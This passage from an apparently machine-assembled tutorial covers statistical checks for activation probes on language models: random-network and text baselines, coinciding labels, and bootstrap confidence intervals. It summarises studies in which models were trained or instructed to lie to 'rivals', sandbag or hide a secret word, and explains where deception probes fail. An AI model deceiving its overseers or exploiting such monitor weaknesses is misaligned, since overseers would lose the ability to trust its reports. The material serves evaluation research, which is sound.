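Pimentel and colleagues discuss and largely accept the reply that probing should measure ease of extraction, but they complain that nobody has defined it properly and leave the definition to future work. Code length seems a reasonable candidate. It depends on the family of probes and on how one divides the data into blocks, but it reflects how many examples a probe needs, and a researcher with 500 prompts needs to know whether 500 are enough.

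### Networks with random weights

In 2009, neuroscientists showed a dead salmon photographs of people in social situations while it was in an MRI scanner, and found voxels that appeared to respond to the emotions shown. They had tested many voxels without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability methods have a similar problem, because they often return plausible findings for neural networks that have learned nothing.

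The paper's remedy is to run the same analysis on many randomised copies of the network. For a probe, one resets the weights at random, records activations for the same inputs, trains a new probe and notes its score. With B randomised networks, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of randomised networks that score at least as high as the trained one) / (B + 1)

The paper uses B = 100 random networks, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/101 ≈ 0.01. If three of them did at least as well as the trained network, p would be 4/101 ≈ 0.04.

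The first test used the sentiment of 1,000 sentences from film reviews. Linear probes on every layer of BERT beat random guessing by a wide margin, but none did significantly better than probes on randomly initialised copies of BERT.

A random network still tends to give different words different activations, so a probe can learn which words are common in positive reviews. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment, since its advantage over the random networks grew in the later layers and might have been significant with a larger sample.

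For parts of speech, only the middle layers of BERT did significantly better than the random networks. According to the paper, this does not show that the other layers lack the information, since much of it is present in the word embeddings and survives a pass through random layers.

The geography test used probes to check whether a small model, Pythia-160m, represents where places are. The probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations at their names. This time the randomised copies kept the trained embeddings and had random weights only in the layers above. Probes on the embeddings alone reached an R² of about 0.45, meaning that they accounted for about 45% of the variance in the coordinates. With random layers, this fell to about 0.38 by the end of the network. Probes on the trained layers did somewhat better than those on the random ones, and by the last layers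 the difference was about 25 times the standard deviation among random networks. So the model does seem to build up a representation of location, but much of what a probe finds is already in the embeddings.

The test rules out different explanations depending on what is randomised. Keeping the embeddings isolates the contribution of the later layers, while resetting all the weights tests whether training mattered. The paper also lists random rotations of the activations, but these would be useless for this purpose because the weights of a linear probe with an L2 penalty and unstandardised inputs rotate to match, leaving its AUROC unchanged.

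### What the text already gives away

A monitor that reads activations is mainly useful if it catches something that a monitor reading the text would miss. A text monitor is therefore an important baseline, and some probes do badly against it.

*Linear probes rely on textual evidence* tested probes for three behaviours: sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability), sycophancy and bias. The text in such datasets often reveals the behaviour, for instance when a system prompt asks for it or the model mentions it while reasoning. Filtering out this evidence lowered the AUROC by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting. The study also tested probes on models trained to show a behaviour without verbalising it. Probes scored 0.51, practically chance, on the sandbagging model, compared with 0.89 in the unfiltered evaluation, and 0.58 on the bias model, compared with 0.74. The change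 of model could explain part of these last two drops.

*The Illusion of Intent* reports an even larger drop for probes that detect malicious requests. The AUROC fell from 1.0 to below 0.10 after highly predictive words were removed. The paper calls this a collapse, but a probe with no relevant information would score about 0.5. An AUROC below 0.10 means that the probe scores the harmless request higher than the malicious one in more than 90% of pairs, so its score is still strongly, but inversely, related to the label.

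A simpler check, which needs no filtering, is to train an ordinary classifier on the words of the prompt, with the same labels and split, and compare its AUROC with the probe's. If the two are equal, the probe's score is no evidence of anything beyond the words, though this doesn't prove that the probe relies on them.

### Labels that coincide in the training data

When two labels are identical on every training example, more data from the same source can't show which of them a probe detects. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) studies this problem with probes for truth. Other researchers had found that such probes can score below chance on deceptive models, with averages around 0.37. Those scores don't by themselves show that the models have learned to hide the truth or have stopped representing it.

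Jayabahu's experiment is a small game. The system prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and a user who claims to be an ally or a rival asks for it. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. It answers with a single letter, using a code that changes on every trial. If the bit is 1 and the code is L for 0 and K for 1, the labels are as follows:

| Label | Ally asks | Rival asks |
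|---|---|---|
| Truth (the secret bit) | 1 | 1 |
| Prescribed answer | 1 | 0 |
| Prescribed letter | K | L |

The truth and the prescribed answer are always the same on ally trials, so a probe trained only on those trials gets the same weights whichever we use as the label. On rival trials the two labels are opposites, so switching labels swaps the positives and negatives. By the pair-counting rule, the probe's AUROC for the truth and its AUROC for the prescribed answer on rival trials therefore add up to 1.

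Some of the models learned to deceive through reinforcement learning, with rewards for true answers to allies and false answers to rivals. Others were only instructed to deceive rivals. In most cases Jayabahu collected 1,000 trials, trained the probes on 70% of them, and scored the probes on about 150 held-out rival trials. The table gives some of the AUROCs for predicting the truth from the final layer.

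| Model | False answers to rivals | Probe trained on ally trials | Probe trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, rewarded (three runs) | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, rewarded | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-2-9B, instructed | 80% | 0.015 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, rewarded, other training settings | 47% | 0.815 | 1.000 |

A probe trained on both kinds of trial recovers the truth perfectly from the same activations, so the score of 0.006 doesn't mean that the model had discarded the truth. The probe with that score has an AUROC of 0.994 for the prescribed answer. Coinciding labels don't always make a probe fail, because in the last row the probe trained on ally trials mostly followed the truth. The model in that row gave rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, so it was wrong about half the time.

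Mixed training works because the two labels disagree on half the examples. But it also gives the probe about twice as many examples, including labelled rival trials, and Jayabahu didn't compare training sets of equal size. The results therefore show that the truth is decodable, but not how much of the improvement comes from separating the labels. Someone monitoring a model that nobody has yet caught deceiving may have no labelled deceptive examples to train on.

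A more serious limit is that the prompt states the bit, so the probe may be reading a retained copy of the prompt. Jayabahu tested this by making the model infer the bit, for example from a rule about which of two queues is longer. In an instructed Gemma model, the probe trained on both kinds of trial stayed at chance through layer 16 and then rose to 1.000, whereas a stated bit was readable by layer 4. This is evidence against simple copying, but none of the models deceived reliably in this version of the game.

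Refitting the probe for each condition can mislead in a similar way. Jayabahu gave 14 differently worded instructions to Llama-3.1-8B and trained a new probe on the ally trials for each. The AUROCs of these probes on rival trials ranged from 0.08 to 1.00, while a fixed probe trained with a reference instruction scored between 0.875 and 1.00 across the instructions. For one wording, both probes classified every held-out ally trial correctly, but on the same rival trials the refitted probe scored 0.08 and the fixed probe scored 0.986. But a fixed probe isn't always better. One trained on stated bits fell to 0.282 on inferred bits, where a refitted probe reached 1.000.

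Labels can also coincide partially. Many deception probes learn to distinguish an instruction to be honest from an instruction to deceive. If both are equally common, the instruction agrees with whether the model actually lies at a rate of

½ [(1 − lying rate when told to be honest) + lying rate when told to deceive]

One Llama model lied 11.8% of the time when instructed to be honest and 68.8% of the time when instructed to deceive, so it followed the instructions at an average rate of ½ (0.882 + 0.688) = 0.785. If this rate were 1, the data couldn't show whether a probe detects lies or instructions. Computing the rate doesn't require a probe, so there is little reason to leave it out.

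Jayabahu also tried steering, which means adding a multiple of a direction to the activations during a forward pass. On the rewarded Gemma model, the direction from mixed training made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful. This does not show that the model makes no use of the truth, because the doses may have been too small. The largest dose on Gemma was 1.35 times the typical length of the activation vector. In a rewarded Qwen model, a dose of 2.18 times that length made 57% of the answers to rivals truthful on trials where the bit was 1.

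Even that positive result is ambiguous, because the intervention pushes every trial the same way and may only make the model more likely to answer "1", which is correct whenever the bit is 1. The records of how Jayabahu fitted the saved directions are also incomplete. The paper claims only that the truth is decodable and explicitly makes no claim that the model uses it.

### Baselines for the running example

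The researcher with an AUROC of 0.85 would need at least the following comparisons:

| Comparison | Procedure | What it would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Simple properties | Predict the label from prompt length and topic alone | A confound she can name |
| Text classifier | Train on the words of the prompt, with the same split | A score that needs no activations |
| Shuffled labels | Shuffle labels among all 140 scenarios, keep paraphrases together, and repeat the whole procedure | A leak between training and test data, if the average is well above 0.5 |
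| Random networks | Record activations from 100 randomised copies, keeping the labels from the real model's answers | A score that doesn't depend on what the model learned |

She should also check whether another label coincides with hers. If the model answers falsely exactly when the prompt contains a false statement, she can't tell whether the probe detects false statements or upcoming false answers. She would need some prompts that contain a false statement but get a true answer, and others that contain no false statement but get a false answer. To find them, she would have to run the model on many candidate prompts and select from the results.

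If she has measured a confound, she can compute the AUROC only on pairs that match on it. In the length example at the beginning of this section, 3,200 of the 10,000 pairs consist of two long or two short prompts. Suppose the probe always ranks long prompts above short ones. It then gets 6,400 of the unmatched pairs right and the other 400 wrong. If its overall AUROC is 0.85, it ranks 8,500 pairs correctly, so it gets 8,500 − 6,400 = 2,100 of the 3,200 matched pairs right, which is an AUROC of 0.66. The probe would still detect something besides length, but much less than she would infer from 0.85.

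The text classifier may be the hardest of these baselines to beat. If it also scored 0.80, the activations would add only 0.05, and with 40 test scenarios a difference that small could easily be sampling error.

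## How does the bootstrap give a confidence interval for a probe's score?

In the running example, the probe has an AUROC of 0.85 and the text classifier has 0.80. To decide whether the probe is really better, the researcher needs to know how much both scores would change with other test scenarios. She could measure this by repeatedly writing 40 new scenarios, running the model on them and scoring both classifiers, but she has only one test set.

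Efron (1979), in *Bootstrap Methods*, showed how to estimate this variation by treating the sample as if it were the population. A computer draws n examples from the n in the sample, with replacement, so some examples appear several times and about 37% don't appear. It computes the statistic on this resample and repeats the procedure many times. The results vary by roughly as much as the statistic would vary across fresh samples from the population. One of Efron's examples was the error rate of a linear discriminant, which is a linear classifier.

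### What a 95% interval means

The interval estimates the AUROC this probe would have on all scenarios of the kind the researcher sampled. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calls such an unseen collection a super-population and treats the questions in a test as random draws from it.

A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that, if repeated on many test sets, would produce an interval containing the true value for 95% of them. This percentage is the procedure's coverage. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) point out in *Position* that people often misread such an interval as having a 95% probability of containing the true value. That interpretation applies to a Bayesian credible interval, which also requires a prior distribution for the true value.

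If the researcher repeated the experiment with a second test set of the same size, the new AUROC would fall inside the first 95% interval only about 83% of the time, because both estimates vary.

### The percentile interval

For a probe that is already trained, the procedure is short:

1. Save the probe's score and the label for each of the n test examples.
2. Draw n examples with replacement, keeping each score with its label.
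3. Compute the AUROC of this resample.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a few thousand times.
5. Sort the AUROCs and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as the ends of the interval.

The bootstrap usually takes seconds because the language model doesn't have to run again. The probe also stays fixed. Refitting it in each resample would measure how much the result depends on the training data.

The six examples used earlier to compute an AUROC by hand had positives at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and negatives at 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1. One resample might contain the positives 0.9, 0.4 and 0.4 and the negatives 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1. The positive at 0.9 is higher than all three negatives, and each copy of the positive at 0.4 is higher than one. The AUROC is 5 / 9 ≈ 0.56, compared with 0.83 for the original six. Another resample might leave out the positive at 0.4, which would give an AUROC of 1.

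With 2,000 resamples, the ends of the interval are roughly the 50th smallest and the 50th largest AUROC. These ends vary between runs by about 6% of the AUROC's standard error if the distribution is roughly normal. More resamples would reduce this variation but add no information about the population.

A resample may also contain only positives or only negatives, which leaves no pairs to count and makes the AUROC undefined. With six examples, three of them positive, this happens in 1 of 32 resamples on average. With 40 scenarios, half of them positive, it practically never happens. But if only three of the 40 were positive, about 4% of resamples would contain no positives. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (Phalod, 2026) discards such resamples. This is harmless when they are rare, but when they are common it hides the fact that three examples are too few for any method to reveal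 much about positives.

The alternative is to resample within classes, drawing 100 examples with replacement from the 100 positives and another 100 from the 100 negatives. Every resample then has both classes in their original proportions. This suits the running example because the researcher chose the class sizes. If she had taken prompts as they came, the number of positives would have depended partly on chance, and resampling all the examples together would reflect that.

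The same steps work for other statistics. For instance, *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) reports bootstrap intervals for the effects of interventions on a model's components.

### Adjusting the percentiles

An AUROC can't exceed 1, so a probe that scores 0.85 has more room to fall than to rise, and its resampled AUROCs tend to have a longer tail on the lower side. In 1987 Efron published a correction for such cases, the bias-corrected and accelerated interval (BCa). It uses the same resamples but reads off different percentiles:

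percentile = Φ( z₀ + (z₀ + z) / (1 − a(z₀ + z)) )

Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal, and z is −1.96 for the lower end and +1.96 for the upper end. The bias correction z₀ depends on the share of resampled AUROCs that fall below the original one. If that share is exactly half, z₀ is 0. The acceleration a measures how quickly the standard error changes with the true value. To compute it, one leaves out each example in turn and recomputes the AUROC:

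a = Σ dᵢ³ / [6 (Σ dᵢ²)^(3/2)]

where dᵢ is the average of these leave-one-out AUROCs minus the one without example i. If z₀ and a are both zero, the formula returns the usual 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles.

Suppose 48% of the resampled AUROCs are below 0.85, so z₀ = −0.05, and a is also −0.05. The formula then gives the 1.1th and 95.5th percentiles as the ends of the interval. Both ends move down, which makes sense for a score near its upper limit.

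BCa doesn't fix every problem with small samples. *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* (2014) says that the percentile interval "badly under-covers in small samples".

 For the mean of 20 normally distributed values, for example, it is about 9% too narrow, and BCa corrects the asymmetry but not this.

Bowyer and colleagues measured such failures for accuracy by simulating 80,000 test sets of 3 to 100 questions with known true accuracies and checking how often each kind of interval contained the truth. At 100 questions, the textbook 95% interval (the mean plus or minus 1.96 standard errors) contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals also fell short, and both did worse on smaller sets. A Bayesian interval and the Wilson interval, a formula designed for proportions, did well at every size. In a separate simulation, bootstrap intervals also contained the true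 F1 score less often than they should. Like the AUROC, the F1 score isn't a simple average. Bowyer and colleagues didn't test the AUROC, so their results are a reason to be cautious about a probe's interval, but they don't show how wrong it is.

### The running example by formula

For independent examples, there is a formula to check a bootstrap against. Hanley and McNeil give the squared standard error of an AUROC A as

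SE² = [A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₀ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n₁n₀)

for n₁ positives and n₀ negatives. Q₁ is the probability that two random positives both score higher than a random negative. Q₂ is the probability that one random positive scores higher than two random negatives. These terms account for the fact that pairs share examples. If all 10,000 pairs in the running example were independent, only the first term would remain, and the standard error would be an absurdly small 0.004.

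One can count Q₁ and Q₂ directly from the data or approximate them from the AUROC alone:

Q₁ = A / (2 − A)

Q₂ = 2A² / (1 + A)

For the 109 CT images that Hanley and McNeil analysed, both methods give a standard error of 0.032. The approximation is useful for judging an AUROC published without an interval, since the only other numbers it requires are the class sizes.

With A = 0.85, Q₁ is 0.739, Q₂ is 0.781 and A² is 0.7225. The table compares two extreme assumptions, that the five paraphrases of each scenario count as five independent examples, or that they are so redundant that they count as one.

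| | 100 positives, 100 negatives | 20 positives, 20 negatives |
|---|---|---|
| A(1 − A) | 0.128 | 0.128 |
| (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) | 1.646 | 0.316 |
| (n₀ − 1)(Q₂ − A²) | 5.800 | 1.113 |
| Sum divided by n₁n₀ | 0.00076 | 0.00389 |
| Standard error | 0.028 | 0.062 |
| 95% interval (A ± 1.96 SE) | 0.80 to 0.90 | 0.73 to 0.97 |

The AUROC is 0.85 in both columns, but the interval in the second column is more than twice as wide. A text classifier's AUROC of 0.80 is at the edge of the first interval and well inside the second.

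These intervals are symmetric, so they can extend past 1 when the AUROC is high. *Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling* gives an example with an AUROC of 0.9 and only ten positives, where two standard errors either side give 0.77 to 1.03. Computing the interval for log(A / (1 − A)), where A is the AUROC, and converting the ends back keeps it below 1. For the 20 and 20 scenarios, this gives 0.68 to 0.94 instead of 0.73 to 0.97. The choice of method therefore matters when there are few scenarios, and the true AUROC here could plausibly be below 0.7.

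Another common formula, by DeLong, DeLong and Clarke-Pearson (1988), avoids the approximations for Q₁ and Q₂. Stata's *roctab*, a command in a widely used statistics program, applies it by default. For each positive, one computes the share of negatives that it outranks, and for each negative, the share of positives that outrank it. The variance of the AUROC is then

var(positives' shares) / n₁ + var(negatives' shares) / n₀

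In the six-example case, the positives' shares are 1, 1 and 0.5, and the negatives' shares are 0.67, 0.83 and 1. The variances are 0.083 and 0.028, so the standard error is √(0.083/3 + 0.028/3) ≈ 0.19. An AUROC of 0.83 from six examples is therefore compatible with chance.

Both formulas require independent examples. The review *Artificial Intelligence for Breast MRI Lesion Classification* warns that the Hanley–McNeil approximation may understate the uncertainty when several lesions come from one patient. The same problem arises when several examples are paraphrases of one scenario.

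### Resampling scenarios instead of prompts

A bootstrap that draws individual prompts has this problem too. It treats the 200 prompts as independent and gives an interval of about 0.80 to 0.90, however similar the paraphrases are.

The cluster bootstrap draws whole clusters, which are groups of examples that are not independent. In the running example, each resample consists of 20 draws from the 20 positive scenarios and 20 draws from the 20 negative ones. Each draw includes all five paraphrases of a scenario, so a scenario drawn twice contributes ten prompts. The rest of the procedure is unchanged, except that for BCa the researcher leaves out one scenario at a time rather than one prompt.

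On real data, a model may answer three paraphrases of a scenario falsely and two truthfully. Such a scenario belongs to neither class, so the bootstrap has to draw scenarios from all 40 together and let the number of positives vary.

The cluster bootstrap doesn't require anyone to say how redundant the paraphrases are, because the data determine that. For a rough calculation without resampling, survey statisticians use the design effect:

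design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of examples per cluster and ρ is the correlation between examples from the same cluster. The variance grows by this factor and the standard error by its square root. For an AUROC, the correlation that matters is the one between the shares in DeLong's formula. With m = 5 and a standard error of 0.0275 for independent prompts, the running example gives:

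| ρ | Design effect | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.028 | 0.80 to 0.90 |
| 0.28 | 2.1 | 0.040 | 0.77 to 0.93 |
| 0.74 | 4.0 | 0.055 | 0.74 to 0.96 |
| 1 | 5 | 0.062 | 0.73 to 0.97 |

The two middle values come from real evaluations, although these measured accuracy rather than AUROC. Miller computed standard errors with and without clustering for Anthropic models on MGSM, a test of 250 maths problems, each given in ten languages. The clustered standard error was 1.88 times as large as the unclustered one, which implies a ρ of about 0.28. On DROP, which has many questions about each passage of text, the ratio was 3.05.

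The value of 0.74 comes from *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026), a single-author preprint that tested the design effect on GSM-Symbolic, a set of school maths problems with many variants of each template. One small model's scores on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points when every problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when they came from ten templates. The design effect predicted that the standard deviation would grow by a factor of 2.8, but on held-out problems it grew by a factor of 3.5. Most of the gap arose because the pool of templates was small, so samples from many templates overlapped and varied less than the formula assumes. Correcting for this raised the prediction to 3.5.

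Qiu also measured how often the intervals contained the true score:

| Templates × variants | Ignoring templates | Resampling templates |
|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 99% | 98% |
| 50 × 2 | 92% | 97% |
| 20 × 5 | 69% | 93% |
| 10 × 10 | 51% | 85% |

The cluster bootstrap is a large improvement, but its coverage is still too low when there are few clusters. The ten templates in the last row were spread over three difficulty levels, leaving only three or four per level. The running example, with 20 scenarios in each class, is closer to the second row. With very few clusters, Qiu recommends estimating ρ from earlier data and widening the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect. This brought coverage to 93–98% on the concentrated test sets.

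*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions rather than individual paraphrases, and *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library for comparing models with paired and clustered data.

*Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) gives bootstrap confidence intervals for only some of its results. An activation oracle is a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words. In this study, the oracles had to name a secret word that the other model had learned to conceal, and the AUROC measured how well an oracle's confidence separated its correct answers from its incorrect ones. The study used 20 secret words, 100 prompts for the model with the secret and three questions for the oracle, making 6,000 combinations.

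For one oracle and its best confidence method, the AUROC was 0.940 (interval 0.934 to 0.946). That interval was computed as if the 6,000 answers were independent, although there are 300 about each secret word. If the correlation ρ between answers about the same word were only 0.05, the design effect would be 1 + 299 × 0.05 ≈ 16, and the interval would be √16 = 4 times as wide, at about 0.92 to 0.96. The true ρ may be higher or lower, but accuracy differed by an order of magnitude between words, which suggests that answers about the same word are correlated.

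Torrielli and colleagues did resample whole secret words to check which confidence methods were better than others. They also ran a version that drew words, prompts and questions with replacement at the same time and kept every combination of the ones drawn. This is sensible because each prompt recurs with all 20 words, so answers to the same prompt may be related too. In both versions, the main comparisons came out the same way in at least 98% of resamples. This supports the ranking of the methods for other words, but the paper doesn't report how wide the interval for each AUROC becomes. (Confusingly, it also uses "bootstrap" as the name of one of the confidence methods, which asks the oracle the same question 20 times.)

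The same issue could arise in the running example if the researcher wrote her paraphrases with the same five sentence templates for every scenario. Prompts would then be related through their template as well as their scenario. With only five templates, she could learn little about how well the probe would do on a sixth.

### Comparing two probes

If the text classifier has an AUROC of 0.80 on the same 40 scenarios, treating the paraphrases as fully redundant gives it an interval of 0.66 to 0.94. The probe's interval is 0.73 to 0.97. Although the two intervals overlap from 0.73 to 0.94, they aren't enough to determine whether the data are sufficient to distinguish the probe's performance from the text classifier's.

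What matters is the uncertainty of the difference. *Sample size and power analysis for ROC AUC differences in diagnostic tests* gives its variance as the sum of the two variances minus twice their covariance. The covariance is usually positive when both classifiers see the same scenarios, because a test set that happens to be easy raises both scores. With standard errors of 0.062 and 0.071, the interval for the difference of 0.05 depends on the correlation between the two AUROCs across test sets:

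| Correlation | Standard error of the difference | 95% interval for the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.095 | −0.14 to 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 0.067 | −0.08 to 0.18 |
| 0.9 | 0.031 | −0.01 to 0.11 |
| 0.95 | 0.023 | 0.01 to 0.09 |

In the last row, the interval for the difference excludes zero, so the probe is better by the usual standard, even though the separate intervals are as wide as before. A correlation that high would mean the two classifiers make errors on nearly the same scenarios, which is plausible if the probe mostly detects information already in the words.

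Even when two scores are uncorrelated, checking whether their intervals overlap is too strict a test for a difference. For two independent scores with equal standard errors, the 95% intervals stop overlapping when the difference reaches 3.9 standard errors, but a difference of 2.8 is significant at the 5% level. If two such symmetric intervals don't overlap, though, the difference is significant whatever the correlation.

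The paired bootstrap automatically accounts for the correlation. In each resample, the researcher draws one set of scenarios, computes both AUROCs on it and saves the difference. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of these differences form the interval. Drawing separate resamples for the probe and the text classifier would give the result in the first row of the table, no matter how similar the two classifiers are.

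Phalod used a paired bootstrap with 2,000 resamples to compare two measures of a language model's confidence in its answers: the probability it assigned to an answer and its own judgement of whether the answer was correct. Both measures predicted the same correctness labels. On one set of science questions, the AUROC for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model was 0.555 with the first measure and 0.886 with the second. These were not activation probes, but the same procedure can compare any two scores that predict the same labels.

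### When the score is perfect

Suppose a probe classifies all 200 test prompts correctly. Every resample then contains only correct classifications, so every resampled accuracy is 1 and the bootstrap interval runs from 1 to 1. If the probe ranks every positive above every negative, the interval for the AUROC also runs from 1 to 1. Drawing more resamples doesn't help, and neither do the other methods described so far. The Hanley–McNeil and DeLong standard errors are both zero, and BCa fails because no resampled AUROC lies below the original, which makes z₀ infinite.

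An interval can also have zero width when the score is at chance. In the study by Torrielli and colleagues, one oracle gave a confidence of 100 for almost every answer. Nearly all pairs were ties, so the AUROC was 0.500, with a reported interval of 0.500 to 0.500.

When a probe makes no errors on the test set, the rule of three gives a lower bound on its accuracy. If the true error rate is p, the probability of no errors in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n. With 200 independent prompts, the error rate could be as high as 3/200 = 0.015, so the lower bound on accuracy is 0.985. If only the 40 scenarios are independent, the lower bound is 1 − 3/40 = 0.925.

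Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian interval for small samples, and both remain usable at a perfect score. They also discuss the Clopper–Pearson interval, which guarantees its coverage but tends to be too wide. The lower bounds are similar:

| Method | 200 of 200 correct | 40 of 40 correct |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap | 1 | 1 |
| Rule of three (one-sided) | 0.985 | 0.925 |
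| Wilson | 0.981 | 0.912 |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0.982 | 0.912 |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 0.982 | 0.914 |

The rule of three gives slightly higher bounds because it puts the whole 5% on one side, while the other intervals put 2.5% on each.

An AUROC of 1 is harder to handle because the 10,000 pairs are not independent trials. One conservative approach matches each of the 20 positive scenarios with a different negative one and uses one paraphrase from each. These 20 pairs share no scenarios, so they are independent, and the probe ranks each correctly with probability A, its true AUROC. Solving A²⁰ = 0.05 gives a lower bound of 0.86. This bound ignores most of the data, but it is more informative than an interval from 1 to 1.

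By the same calculation, Jayabahu's AUROCs of 1.000 on about 150 held-out trials would have a lower bound of about 0.96, if the trials were independent and half of them had each value of the secret bit. A perfect score on 20 scenarios, ten in each class, would have a lower bound of only about 0.74.

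## What uncertainty does a bootstrap interval leave out?

In the running example, the bootstrap interval for the AUROC is 0.73 to 0.97 if the five paraphrases of a scenario count as one example. Each resample changes only the test scenarios. The trained probe, the layer, the language model and the source of the prompts stay the same, so the interval can't reflect how much the AUROC depends on them.

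Whether this matters depends on the claim. If the researcher wants to use this exact probe on this model, with prompts like those in her test set, the interval measures the uncertainty she cares about. If she wants to claim that 500 prompts are enough to train a good probe for false answers, she also needs to know how a probe trained on 500 other prompts would have done.

### The training set

To include uncertainty from the training data, the researcher refits the probe in each resample. She draws 100 training scenarios with replacement, trains a new probe on them, and scores it on 40 test scenarios, also drawn with replacement. Suppose refitting alone gives the AUROC a standard deviation of 0.03. The test set contributes a standard error of 0.062, so the total standard error is √(0.062² + 0.03²) ≈ 0.069 and the interval widens to 0.71 to 0.99.

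She should use the spread of these AUROCs but not their average. A resample of 100 scenarios contains only about 63 different ones, so the refitted probes will usually do somewhat worse than the original.

When there is no separate test set, it is a mistake to resample all 140 scenarios and then split the result into 100 for training and 40 for testing, because copies of the same scenario can land on both sides. The chance that a given test scenario also occurs among the 100 training draws is 1 − (139/140)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 51%. With more dimensions than examples, the probe can memorise its training scenarios whatever their labels are. If memorised prompts always get more extreme scores than new ones, random labels would give an AUROC of about 0.88, because only the 24% of pairs in which both scenarios are new would be ranked at chance.

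Out-of-bag evaluation avoids this by testing each refitted probe only on the scenarios that its resample left out, about 51 of the 140. Averaging the AUROC over many resamples uses every scenario for testing. The estimate tends to be a little low because each probe is trained on only about 89 different scenarios.

Cross-validation also trains several probes and averages their scores. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021) proved in *Cross-validation* that, for ordinary linear regression, this average estimates the average error of models fitted to other training sets from the same population, rather than the error of the final model. They found the same for most popular estimates of prediction error, including bootstrap ones. The proof doesn't cover penalised logistic regression, but it still seems safer to read a cross-validated AUROC as a score for the training procedure than for one particular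 probe.

The usual interval around a cross-validated score can also be much too narrow, because it treats the scores from the folds as independent even though each example is used for both training and testing. In the running example, any two of the five cross-validation probes share 60 of their 80 training scenarios. Bates and colleagues propose a nested scheme to estimate the variance, which *Fast Computation of Nested Cross-Validation for Penalized Regression* (2026) describes as resampling the entire cross-validation procedure. The scheme gave approximately correct coverage in many of Bates and colleagues' examples.

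### The layer

Suppose the researcher had scored a probe from each of 32 layers on the test set and reported the best. Even if no layer contained any information about false answers, the best AUROC would usually be above 0.5. For a probe without signal and 100 examples of each class, Hanley and McNeil's formula gives a standard error of 0.041. The largest of 32 independent normal values is on average 2.07 standard deviations above the mean, so the expected best AUROC is 0.5 + 2.07 × 0.041 ≈ 0.585. If the paraphrases are fully redundant, the test set has only 20 independent examples of each class, and the expected best is much higher:

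| Independent layers tried | 100 positives, 100 negatives | 20 positives, 20 negatives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| 32 | 0.585 | 0.69 |
| 96 | 0.60 | 0.73 |

Layers in a real model all add to the same residual stream, so their AUROCs are correlated and the bias is smaller. If every pair of layers had AUROCs with a correlation of 0.9, the excess over 0.5 would be multiplied by √(1 − 0.9) ≈ 0.32. The best of 32 layers would then have an expected AUROC of about 0.53 with 100 examples per class and 0.56 with 20.

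The bootstrap doesn't remove this bias. If the researcher resamples scores from only the best layer, the interval is centred on an AUROC that is too high. Choosing the layer again in each resample would show her how often the best layer changes, but she would still be using the same scenarios to choose the layer and to score it.

In the running example she avoided the problem by choosing the layer within the training set and using the test set once. With too few scenarios for a separate test set, she could run one cross-validation inside another. For each outer fold, she would choose the layer and penalty by cross-validation on the remaining scenarios, refit the probe on all of them, and score it on the outer fold. This is also called nested cross-validation, but it serves a different purpose from Bates and colleagues' scheme of the same name. With five outer folds, five inner folds, 32 layers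 and six penalties, it takes 5 × 960 + 5 = 4,805 fits. The outer folds may choose different layers, so the result describes the whole procedure rather than any one layer. Fixing the layer beforehand, as Sadeghi and Becker did, is simpler but may miss a better one.

*A Heckler in the Hidden State* (Miglani, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a small comparison can depend on this choice. The study used difference-of-means probes to predict whether programs written by six diffusion language models would pass their tests. These models start from a masked text and fill it in over several steps, instead of writing one token at a time. In follow-up experiments, the researchers kept all attempts at the same problem in one fold. But they state openly that they reported the layer with the highest AUROC on the held-out attempts without checking it on further data.

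For DiffuCoder-7B, one of the models, the probe scored 0.842 at its best layer, and a measure of the model's own confidence scored 0.838. Only the probe had a choice of layers. With just 19 problems and five attempts at each, the score of a probe without signal would have a standard error of 0.07 to 0.08. The difference of 0.004 is therefore no evidence that the probe is better, and Miglani and colleagues don't claim that it is.

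They also disclose that their bootstrap code wrongly merged repeated draws, so a problem drawn three times counted only once. Each resample was therefore a subset of the original problems, which makes the interval for an average over problems about a quarter too narrow.

The shuffled-label test has a related limitation because it reused the probes fitted to the real labels. It correctly repeated the layer selection after each shuffle, but a full test would also refit the probes each time.

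### The probe direction

The bootstrap is less reliable for interpreting a probe's weights than for reporting its score. *Can we trust the bootstrap in high-dimension?* (El Karoui and Purdom, 2015) tested only whether it gives a correct 95% interval for a single coefficient, using linear regression without a penalty, where the number of dimensions d is not much smaller than the number of examples n.

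In one comparison, two common bootstrap methods failed in opposite ways. The pairs bootstrap draws whole examples, keeping each outcome with its inputs. The residual bootstrap keeps the inputs as they are and creates new outcomes by adding randomly drawn residuals (the differences between actual and fitted outcomes) to the fitted values.

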